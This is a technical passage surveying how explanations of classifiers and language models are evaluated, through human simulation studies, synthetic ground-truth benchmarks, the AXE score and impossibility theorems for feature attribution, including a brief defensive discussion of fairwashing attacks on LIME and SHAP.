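Finally, participants who make predictions first without explanations and then with them may improve through practice alone. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recommend a separate group for each condition. They also add a placebo group to check whether any coloured overlay makes people pay more attention. This group sees heatmaps that mark whatever stands out in the picture and do not depend on the classifier.

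### Five methods on text and tables

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network labelled film reviews positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again.

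The study compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchor, prototype, decision boundary, and a composite of these four. Anchor gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same. The prototype method shows the most similar known example in full, such as a whole review or person. The decision boundary method shows the steps from the input to a counterfactual.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns and the last two divide the same 2,166 responses in different ways.

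| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |
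| *Accuracy without explanations* | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Of the twenty changes, only those for LIME on tabular data and prototypes in counterfactual simulation are clearly above zero. The evidence for these two is modest, because about one in twenty comparisons would pass this threshold by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The evidence against the others is also weak, because most of the intervals include a gain of ten points.

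In one example of a failed explanation, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this rating. The changed review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the rating became negative. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it didn't help participants predict the new rating. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

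Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system gave its output. The ratings did not predict participants' accuracy. On text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was almost the same. The composite explanations received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy on either kind of data.

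Colin and colleagues criticise the design because everyone saw the same inputs twice, first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the gains. However, several of the changes are near zero or negative, so practice probably added little. Colin and colleagues also object that participants saw the true labels, which are irrelevant to predicting the model and may have biased them.

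*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaces human participants with a trained computer model. Like people, the simulated participant did best with LIME, then Anchor, then no explanation. It was much more accurate than people, scoring 94% to 100% with LIME compared with their 82%. It also received the explanation for each test input, which Hase and Bansal had deliberately withheld in their forward test.

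### Heatmaps

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation in *HIVE* on 950 people, 50 per experiment. Two were heatmaps, from Grad-CAM and BagNet, a classifier that scores small regions of an image separately and adds up the scores. The other two came from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants did not see the class names, so knowing about birds was little help.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four classes and chose the correct class. For the two heatmap methods, they also chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted, which is forward simulation with the explanation in view. The table gives the results for the CUB bird photographs. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the others.

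| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Chose the correct class (classifier right) | Identified the output (classifier right) | Identified the output (classifier wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested | not tested |

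With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it does not show how much of this belief the explanations caused. Participants still valued explanations, and said they would give them up only for a model that was 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

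On everyday photographs from ImageNet, people identified the heatmap classifiers' output 43% to 48% of the time when the classifier was right and 33% to 36% of the time when it was wrong. Nauta and Seifert attribute some of these figures to ProtoTree, but Kim and colleagues did not test people on this task with the prototype models.

BagNet's result is the most surprising because the task should be easy. BagNet always outputs the class with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart reliably.

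Colin and colleagues showed participants five pictures with the classifier's output and a heatmap, then asked them to predict its output for seven new pictures without heatmaps. Each participant did this three times. To succeed, they had to learn a rule that carried over to new pictures. Of the 1,150 people recruited, about 240 remained in each of three scenarios after screening, or roughly 30 per group.

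In the first scenario, the classifier told huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow. The second used leaves from two plant families that a layperson can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the classifier often confused. In the first and third, the classifier had misclassified half of the pictures shown. The table gives accuracy after the third round for some of the groups.

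| Group | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Placebo heatmap | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

The best method differed between scenarios. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and a third method significantly improved predictions for huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so for leaves, and none of the six methods tested did so for foxes.

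Colin and colleagues found no sign that the fox heatmaps were less faithful or more complicated than the others. They suggest that a heatmap shows which parts of an image the classifier used, but not what about those parts mattered. A heatmap that marks snow is enough to reveal that the classifier uses the background, but when the ears of both kinds of fox are marked, a person still can't tell which ear shape leads to which answer. Heatmaps also helped less when the regions they marked looked alike in the two classes, which supports this explanation, but with three scenarios the evidence is only suggestive.

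### Prototypes

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) reports far better results for prototypes. Participants saw a photograph with its ten strongest prototypes, the matching regions, a confidence value for each match and each prototype's class number. They then guessed which class the model had chosen.

| Model | Correct guesses | Matches that people found similar |
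|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 96.0% | 40.4% |
| TesNet | 92.9% | 43.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 89.9% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 85.4% | 36.7% |
| ProtoPool | 48.8% | 31.7% |

The second column comes from a separate experiment, in which people judged whether a prototype and its matching region showed the same thing. They mostly answered no, even for models whose output people could predict almost perfectly.

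Both results can be true because only one study showed participants the class numbers. If seven of ten prototypes had the number 12, a participant could answer "12" without looking at the pictures, and the instructions told people to look at the numbers. Kim and colleagues left out both class names and similarity scores, and people chose the correct class from ProtoPNet's explanations only 54.5% of the time. The gap between 54.5% and 96% is probably due more to what participants saw than to the model, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

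Davoodi and colleagues criticise *HIVE* for hiding the similarity scores and splitting the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these models work. They also object that it shows prototypes as rectangles, which can cover much more than the region that matched. Both objections are fair, but a test that people can pass by counting labels measures whether they understand the final vote, not what the prototypes mean.

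The experiment also left out the hard cases, because Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. On CUB, only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions met this condition, so its 48.8% comes from an unusually favourable selection. ProtoPool's classes share prototypes, so each prototype came with three class numbers instead of one, which made counting much less useful.

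### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

Counterfactuals have had fewer tests of this kind. Hase and Bansal tested only one counterfactual method separately, the decision boundary method, and it had no clear effect. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment on synthetic images in which counterfactuals did not help people identify the features that biased a model.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared two kinds of counterfactual in a game for which participants could have no prior knowledge. They played zookeepers and chose up to six leaves of each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens. A decision tree predicted from their choice how fast the pack would grow or shrink. The hidden rule was that the pack grew with the amount of plant 2, but only if the meal contained one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

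Kuhl and colleagues ran an experiment with 12 rounds. After every second round, participants saw which choices would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, while the other saw a plausible one, which had to be an example from the training data. The researchers expected plausible counterfactuals to be more useful because they would give a better picture of the data. Excluding inattentive participants left 40 people in the first group and 34 in the second.

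The group with the closest counterfactuals did better, with significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, although the average difference over the whole game was not significant. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a plausible counterfactual was often further from what the participant had chosen, and so harder to learn from. For example, the effect of plant 2 is easy to see when only its amount changes, but not when four plants change at once.

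The two groups did not differ in how useful they found the explanations or in how many relevant plants they could name afterwards. Those with the closest counterfactuals named 2.9 of the five correctly on average, and the others 3.2. Better play therefore did not come with better explicit knowledge. A player can also do well by copying the last counterfactual, so the game measures people's use of an explanation more directly than their ability to predict the model.

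The result may not carry over to loans. An implausible counterfactual about a loan might confuse people because they know a good deal about income and debt, whereas they have no expectations about what an alien should eat.

### Language models that explain themselves

The newest experiments concern large language models, which can explain their own answers in words. A model that answers yes or no acts as a binary classifier. Researchers usually test its explanations by counterfactual simulation, in which someone reads an answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question.

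Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 people and explanations from GPT-4. With the explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

According to participants' comments, an explanation helped them predict the model when it stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

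Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models. The explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of the models' larger gain may come from the set-up, because they could decline to guess and the people could not. The models' predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in this test, but the larger studies that follow used only language models to make the predictions.

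Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs described two real people, such as patients, who differed in one or two features. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without its explanation of its first answer. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model being explained. The same formula gives a gain of 38% for students using LIME on tabular data and about 5% for Hong and Roth's 28 participants, but the tasks are too different to rank the results.

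Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when the men and women changed places.

An explanation could help simply because it contains useful information about the question, whoever wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped slightly more. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another family's. In all five families, another model's explanations gave roughly nine tenths of the gain from the model's own.

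Mayne and colleagues take the remaining difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider cannot infer from their answers. This reading is reasonable because the difference is consistent. The other nine tenths are harder to interpret, because the explanations may describe reasoning that all these models share or may just help the predictor think about the question.

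In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about a passage of text. They compared several forms of explanation for three language models, with GPT-5 mini as the predictor. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
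| The most important sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's justification, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most important evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most important word, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Smoother wording did not help, and single words carried too little context. The step-by-step reasoning was the most useful, but when the predictor used Llama 3's reasoning to predict the other models, an average of 18.2 points of the 24.0-point gain remained. Much of what the predictor learned was therefore about the passage rather than about Llama 3. In one example, the follow-up question asked when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning had nearly given the answer away by noting that the text never mentions such an office.

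In their experiment with yes-or-no questions, Hong and Roth found no advantage for step-by-step reasoning over a justification written after the answer. This may be because the questions did not come with a shared passage.

### Is simulatability the right measure of quality?

The best argument for simulatability is that the alternative measures do badly. People gave high ratings to composite explanations that did not clearly help them, found most wrong predictions convincing, and became far more confident while barely improving. A participant's prediction of the classifier's output is right or wrong regardless of what they think of the explanation. The measure also applies equally to heatmaps, prototypes, counterfactuals and sentences, and researchers don't need to know the true explanation, because they can check predictions against the classifier's output.

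Mayne and colleagues go further and treat simulatability as a measure of faithfulness. They reason that a faithful explanation reveals the model's criteria for a decision, and anyone who knows those criteria can predict related decisions better. This argument is persuasive if the reader can understand the explanation and the explanation covers the feature that changes between those decisions.

The reverse inference, that an explanation is true because it predicts well, is much weaker. Suppose the bank uses only income and missed payments, but nearly everyone it refuses lives in the north of the city. The explanation "the bank refuses people from the north" is false, but it predicts the bank's decisions on ordinary applicants very well. Counterfactual simulation can expose the error if the researcher changes only the address, but not if every changed applicant is another real person, because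 address and income are still linked among real applicants. Mayne and colleagues drew their changed inputs from real data, which keeps the inputs realistic but makes such errors harder to detect. Hong and Roth say that explanations can improve predictions without being faithful.

A faithful explanation can also score badly. BagNet's heatmaps add up exactly to its class scores, yet when its output was correct, people identified it only half the time. Colin and colleagues describe a trade-off between how faithful an explanation is and how easy it is to understand, and they consider it a strength that one score reflects both. The combined score suits someone choosing an explanation for loan applicants, who can't use one that fails on either count. But a researcher trying to improve the method needs to tell the two failures apart, because they need different remedies.

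Testing whether a program can predict the classifier from its explanations can help show why people fail to. If the program succeeds, the explanations contain the information but people can't use it. Adding up BagNet's heatmaps would always give the model's output, so their problem is presentation. If the program also fails, the explanations may lack the necessary information. Simulated participants are better suited to this test than to replacing people, because their predictions matched human ones poorly.

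It is also unclear how much the correctness of an explanation matters to people's understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews experiments in which clearly wrong explanations made people perform worse, in one case even after they had stopped working with the system. Those experiments compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones and measured how well people and AI performed together. A drop in joint performance could reflect lower trust rather than poorer understanding. The comparison also doesn't show whether a 90% correct explanation is noticeably better for a person than a 70% correct one.

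*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of the wider field by Rong and colleagues, which also found that explanations had inconsistent effects on trust, usability, understanding and joint performance. Some inconsistency is to be expected, since the experiments above differ in whether participants could see the explanation during the test, whether it contained the answer, and how often the classifier was wrong.

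## Testing explanations when the right answer is unknown

People want an explanation of a classifier when they don't know how it reaches its decisions. But researchers can directly check whether an explanation is correct only if they already know what the classifier based its decision on, and in those cases nobody needs the explanation.

Deletion tests avoid this problem by measuring how far the classifier's score falls, and simulation by people avoids it by measuring how accurate their predictions are. Some researchers instead create artificial data for which they know the right answer, or look for a measure of quality that doesn't require knowing the answer.

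### Two meanings of "ground truth"

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth", which can be either what determined the label in the data or what influenced the model's prediction. For the classifier that recognises ducks by the water, the bird determined the label "duck", but the water influenced the prediction.

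Suppose a classifier recognizes ducks by the pond around them. A heatmap that correctly highlights the pond will fail if a researcher scores it against an outline that a person has drawn around the duck, because the outline marks the part of the image that determined its label. Comparing the heatmap with the outline can show whether the classifier has learned to use the bird, but only if the heatmap is already known to be correct.

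### Data with planted causes

In a synthetic dataset, the researcher decides what determines the label. For example, a program could draw hummingbirds and label them "ruby-throated" if the throat is red and "rufous" if it is orange. The researcher trains a classifier on these pictures until it is almost always right and assumes it is using the throat. The researcher then checks whether the explanation marks the throat. Nauta and colleagues call this the controlled synthetic data check.

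The assumption fails if another feature always occurs with the planted one. Suppose the program gives every red-throated bird a green back and every orange-throated bird a rust-coloured back.

| Picture | True label | Classifier that uses the throat | Classifier that uses the back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red throat, green back | ruby-throated | ruby-throated | ruby-throated |
| Orange throat, rust-coloured back | rufous | rufous | rufous |
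| Red throat, rust-coloured back (not in the data) | ruby-throated | ruby-throated | rufous |

Both classifiers are 100% accurate on the data. For the classifier that uses the back, a correct explanation fails the check and an incorrect one passes.

The researcher can prevent this by choosing the throat and back colours independently, so that a classifier relying on the back would be right only half the time. Breaking the link in a few pictures isn't enough, because if 2% of the birds had the "wrong" back, that classifier would still be 98% accurate.

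### Removing parts from artificial birds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) relies less on this assumption because it also measures what the classifier responds to. Its dataset contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the software can remove any of these parts and redraw the picture.

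Ordinary deletion tests give the classifier pictures unlike those it was trained on. To avoid this, Hesse and colleagues also remove parts at random from half of the training pictures. For a bird with missing parts, the classifier learns to give equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

A part's measured importance is how much the classifier's score for the bird's species falls when the software removes that part. Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks because this measure treats each part separately. Parts that can substitute for each other therefore seem unimportant, as in other single-deletion tests.

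To compare different kinds of explanation, they convert each one into an importance value for each part. For a heatmap, this is the sum of the values inside the part. They then score three properties from 0 to 1:

- **Completeness** combines the preservation and deletion checks with a check against the parts known to be enough to identify the species. It also includes a penalty for marking parts that don't matter.
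- **Correctness** compares the order of the parts' importance in the explanation with the measured order. A score of 1 means the same order, 0.5 means no relation, and 0 means the opposite order.
- **Contrastivity** uses two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the picture. The explanation for each species should give more importance to the parts which that species shares. Guessing would score about 0.5.

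Checking explanations against known parts has some of the same weakness as testing them with planted causes. Several combinations of parts may each be enough to identify a species, and an explanation gets a full score for giving any of them, even if the classifier used a different one.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of classifier and explanation method. In 2025 Turbé and colleagues ran the same tests on four part-prototype models, including their own ProtoFM. The table gives some of the results. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks.

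| Explanation | Year | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 2023 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients on VGG16 | 2023 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 | 2023 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM on VGG16 | 2023 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 2023 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| ProtoPNet | 2023 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
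| PIP-Net | 2025 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 2025 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| ProtoViT | 2025 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| ProtoFM | 2025 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Most methods found the right parts but ranked them badly. Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 scored 0.59 for correctness, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.18. Grad-CAM did slightly better than Integrated Gradients on VGG16 but clearly worse on ResNet-50, so a ranking of methods on one network may not hold for another.

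ProtoPNet's 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so it tended to rank the parts in the wrong order, partly because of where it drew its patches. Of 1,000 patches it matched to prototypes, 26% touched no part of the bird, and only 51% touched a part that also appeared in the prototype.

PIP-Net's zero for contrastivity looks even worse, but it could mean that the explanations didn't differ, rather than that they pointed to the wrong parts. The formula counts a tie as a failure, and PIP-Net used only two prototypes per decision on average, so its explanations for the two other species may often have been equally empty. Turbé and colleagues instead conclude that its prototypes often miss the features that distinguish the species.

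Turbé and colleagues report that ProtoFM's overall score of 0.92 beats all 24 earlier combinations. That number matches an average of five scores, including the classifier's accuracy and how little it depends on the background, whereas Hesse and colleagues averaged only the three in the table. BagNet scores higher than ProtoFM on both averages, with 0.89 against 0.88 on three scores and 0.94 against 0.92 on five. These gaps are small, since retraining alone changed some overall scores in the 2023 study by up to 0.04, but they don't support the claim that ProtoFM did best.

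A simple reason for BagNet's lead is that it adds up separate scores for small regions, which nearly fits the assumption behind the measured importance that each part acts independently. For a network that combines parts in more complicated ways, a low score may mean that the explanation is poor or that the assumption doesn't hold.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

In 2026 Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to other kinds of data. They turned the artificial birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. They then turned each silhouette into a time series by tracing its outline and recording the distance from the centre. To measure the importance of the wings in a time series, for example, the software removes the wings from the picture and computes the series again.

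For tabular data, they generated inputs with three features, each with a value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is positive if

0.5 sin(π*x*₁/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*₂/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*₃/2) > 0.6

A feature's measured importance is the change in the trained model's output when that feature drops by one step. This measurement describes the model and not the labels, so the model doesn't need to be accurate. This matters because the time series model had an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of only 0.63.

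They tested nine explanation methods. The table shows how similar the explanations' importance values are to the measured ones, where 1 is a perfect match. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP, and RISE hides random parts of the input and records the effect on the output.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
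| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |

No method did well on every kind of data it was tested on. The ranking also depended on which score was used. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity but the highest result, 0.93, on a second measure, which tests how well the explanation separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. Plain gradients scored 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance.

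The 0.98 for plain gradients on tables is less impressive than it looks, because the test compares the gradient with nearly the same quantity. A gradient is the change in output for a very small change in a feature, and the "right answer" is the change in output for a step of 0.01.

A larger step could give a different answer that is also right for the same formula. When *x*₁ = 1 and the other two features are 0.2, the weighted sum above is 0.616, so the label is positive, and *x*₁ contributes 0.5 of the sum. But the sine curve is almost flat at *x*₁ = 1, so lowering *x*₁ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while lowering *x*₂ by one step reduces it by 0.0037. By this measure, *x*₂ is about 60 times as important as *x*₁. If the researcher set each feature to zero instead, *x*₁ would be more than six times as important as *x*₂.

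### A score that needs no right answer

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose three principles for judging feature importance on tabular data:

1. Local contextualization: the best explanation may differ from one input to another.
2. Model relativism: the best explanation may differ from one model to another.
3. On-manifold evaluation: an explanation's score should not depend on what the model does with unrealistic inputs.

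Tests that compare explanations with a fixed answer can miss changes in the model or the input. An answer based on the input, such as an outline around a duck, stays the same when the model changes, while one based on the model, such as the weights of a linear formula, stays the same for every input. Measures that compare only the order and signs of the features also overlook large differences between models, giving an explanation the same score whether the model's two weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98.

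One objection to using a linear formula's weights as explanations is that they give the same answer for every applicant. This objection holds if importance means the applicant's difference from the average. But if importance means the effect of a change, the same answer is right for everybody, because a given change in income changes the formula's output by the same amount for every applicant.

Sensitivity tests break the third principle. One such test, PGI, adds random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. Another, PGU, does the same with the lowest-ranked features, where the output should change little if the explanation is good. Both can create applicants who couldn't exist, such as one whose tax no longer matches their income.

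Rawal and colleagues developed a score called AXE that uses only real inputs. For each input, it works as follows:

1. Take the *n* features that the explanation ranks as most important, ignoring signs.
2. Ignore all the other features in the dataset.
3. Find the *k* inputs that are closest on the features that remain.
4. Predict the model's output from its outputs for those neighbours.
5. Check whether the prediction matches the model's actual output.

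The AXE score is the share of inputs for which the prediction is right.

Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone with an income of at least €40,000, and it refuses Ana. According to one explanation, her income mattered most, and according to another, her years at her current address did.

| Applicant | Income | Years at address | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 5 | refuse |
| Ben | 28 | 12 | refuse |
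| Cem | 32 | 1 | refuse |
| Dora | 33 | 20 | refuse |
| Eva | 50 | 5 | grant |
| Finn | 52 | 4 | grant |
| Gita | 55 | 6 | grant |

With *n* = 1 and *k* = 3, Ana's neighbours by income are Ben, Cem and Dora. The bank refused all three, so the prediction is "refuse", which is right. Her neighbours by years at address are Eva, Finn and Gita, who all got loans, so the prediction is wrong. AXE correctly ranks the first explanation higher.

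### Explanations that hide discrimination

Fairwashing means using explanations to make a discriminatory model look fair. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to it because they run the model on artificial inputs. In an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019, a model uses a protected attribute such as race or gender to decide real cases, but uses a harmless feature on the artificial inputs, so the explanation names the harmless feature.

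Rawal and colleagues applied this attack to one credit dataset and two criminal justice datasets, which gave them ten discriminatory models. They wrote some explanations that named the protected attribute and others that named a harmless feature, then checked which kind scored higher on each measure.

AXE rated the true explanations as better for all ten models, PGI for seven and PGU for three. For one credit model that favoured men, PGI scored the explanations that hid gender higher (0.148) than those that named it (0.032), while AXE scored them lower (0.68 against 1.00). PGI and PGU also run the model on artificial inputs, so a model built to fool LIME or SHAP can fool them too.

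This is good evidence against relying on PGI and PGU when someone may have manipulated the model. It is weaker evidence for AXE, because the models decided real cases by the protected attribute alone. That attribute was therefore both the feature the models used and the best predictor of their output.

### Features that predict without being used

AXE goes wrong when the features that predict a model's decisions are not the ones the model uses, as with the bank that ignored addresses but mostly refused people from the north of the city. Suppose this bank grants loans only to people with a high income and no missed payments, and has equal numbers of applicants with each combination of the two. Suppose also that everyone who gets a loan lives in the south and all the other applicants live in the north.

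With *n* = 1, an explanation that names the address gets a perfect AXE score, because an applicant's neighbours by address all received the same decision. An explanation that names income gets about 0.75, since half of the people with a high income are refused, and one that names missed payments gets the same. AXE therefore gives its highest score to the explanation that names the one feature the bank doesn't use.

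This happens because AXE uses only the data, the model's outputs and the explanations. It never runs the model on a changed input, so it can't detect whether changing the address would change the decision.

Rawal and colleagues would probably answer that an explanation should help people predict the model. They cite user studies, including the one by Colin and colleagues, as the inspiration for AXE. A person who is told "the address matters most" will correctly predict every decision about the bank's current applicants.

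That is a good answer for someone who only wants to predict decisions about similar applicants. But an applicant who moved south to get a loan would still be refused, and an auditor would wrongly accuse the bank of discriminating by address. AXE could also fail to detect an explanation that hides racial discrimination by naming a feature closely linked to race.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, apply AXE to groups of models that make similar predictions. They strengthen the second principle to say that a good score should favour different explanations for two such models if the models work differently. AXE can do this only if the models' predictions differ somewhere in the data. The two hummingbird classifiers, one using the throat and the other the back, give the same answer for every picture in the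 data, so any given explanation would get the same AXE score for both. The claim that AXE can determine when a model uses a protected attribute is therefore too strong, because AXE can only determine when the attribute predicts the model's output.

### Circular tests

Rawal and colleagues also accuse sensitivity tests of circularity. Many of these tests treat the importance values as a prediction of how the model will respond to changes. If *I* is the list of importance values, the predicted output for a changed input *z* is

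*f*(*x*) + *I* · (*z* − *x*)

The test measures how far the output predicted from the explanation *I* is from the real output *f*(*z*), averaged over many artificial inputs *z*. But several explanation methods choose *I* to minimize this kind of error, so the choice of artificial inputs determines which method scores best. With squared error and random noise around *x*, the best *I* is the one that LIME gives, and it approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the artificial inputs replace features with their average values, and the test weights them suitably, the best *I* is the one that SHAP gives.

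An importance value can be exactly right on one test and wrong on another. For example, *f*(*x*) = *x*² has a slope of 2 at *x* = 1, so 2 is the best importance value for a test that makes tiny changes to *x*. If the test instead replaces *x* with its average, 0, the best value is 1, because both *x* and the output fall by 1.

Sensitivity tests are still useful despite this objection. If an applicant wants to know the effect of a small raise, a test that changes income slightly measures what she asked about, and the gradient should score best. The mistake is to present one such test as a neutral way to compare all methods. The same objection applies to AXE, because a method that searched for the features with the best nearest-neighbour predictions would get the best possible AXE score.

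### What feature importance cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that some popular methods can't reliably answer an applicant's question at all. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, which both SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

- **Completeness**, in a different sense from the Co-12 property, means that the importance values add up to the model's output for *x* minus its average output for a baseline. The baseline may be the training data or a single reference input.
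- **Linearity** means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's importance depends only on its own function.

The question is how the model's output changes when one feature moves by up to *δ* from its present value, for example whether a raise would help or hurt. The theorem assumes that the feature can take values beyond this range on both sides, and that the baseline includes some of those values. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a class rich enough to include models that behave in any way within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

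Suppose a person uses only the importance values to decide between two possible behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling". Let the specificity be the worst-case probability of a right answer when the model is rising, and the sensitivity the same when it is falling. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule for reading the importance values can guarantee better results than guessing.

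One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the applicant's value be 10, and consider two models:

| Value of the feature | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

By completeness, the feature's importance is 5 − 0 = 5 in both models, but increasing the feature from 10 to 12 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. The importance value depends on the model's output at the distant baseline, so it can be the same for two models that respond in opposite ways to small changes near the applicant.

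This is a worst-case result, so it may not describe trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the importance values to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guesses in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image results may be partly because the researchers asked about single pixels.

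The theorem doesn't apply if the model is known to be linear, and plain gradients do answer the question for small enough changes. SHAP's values still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, but the applicant was asking about something else.

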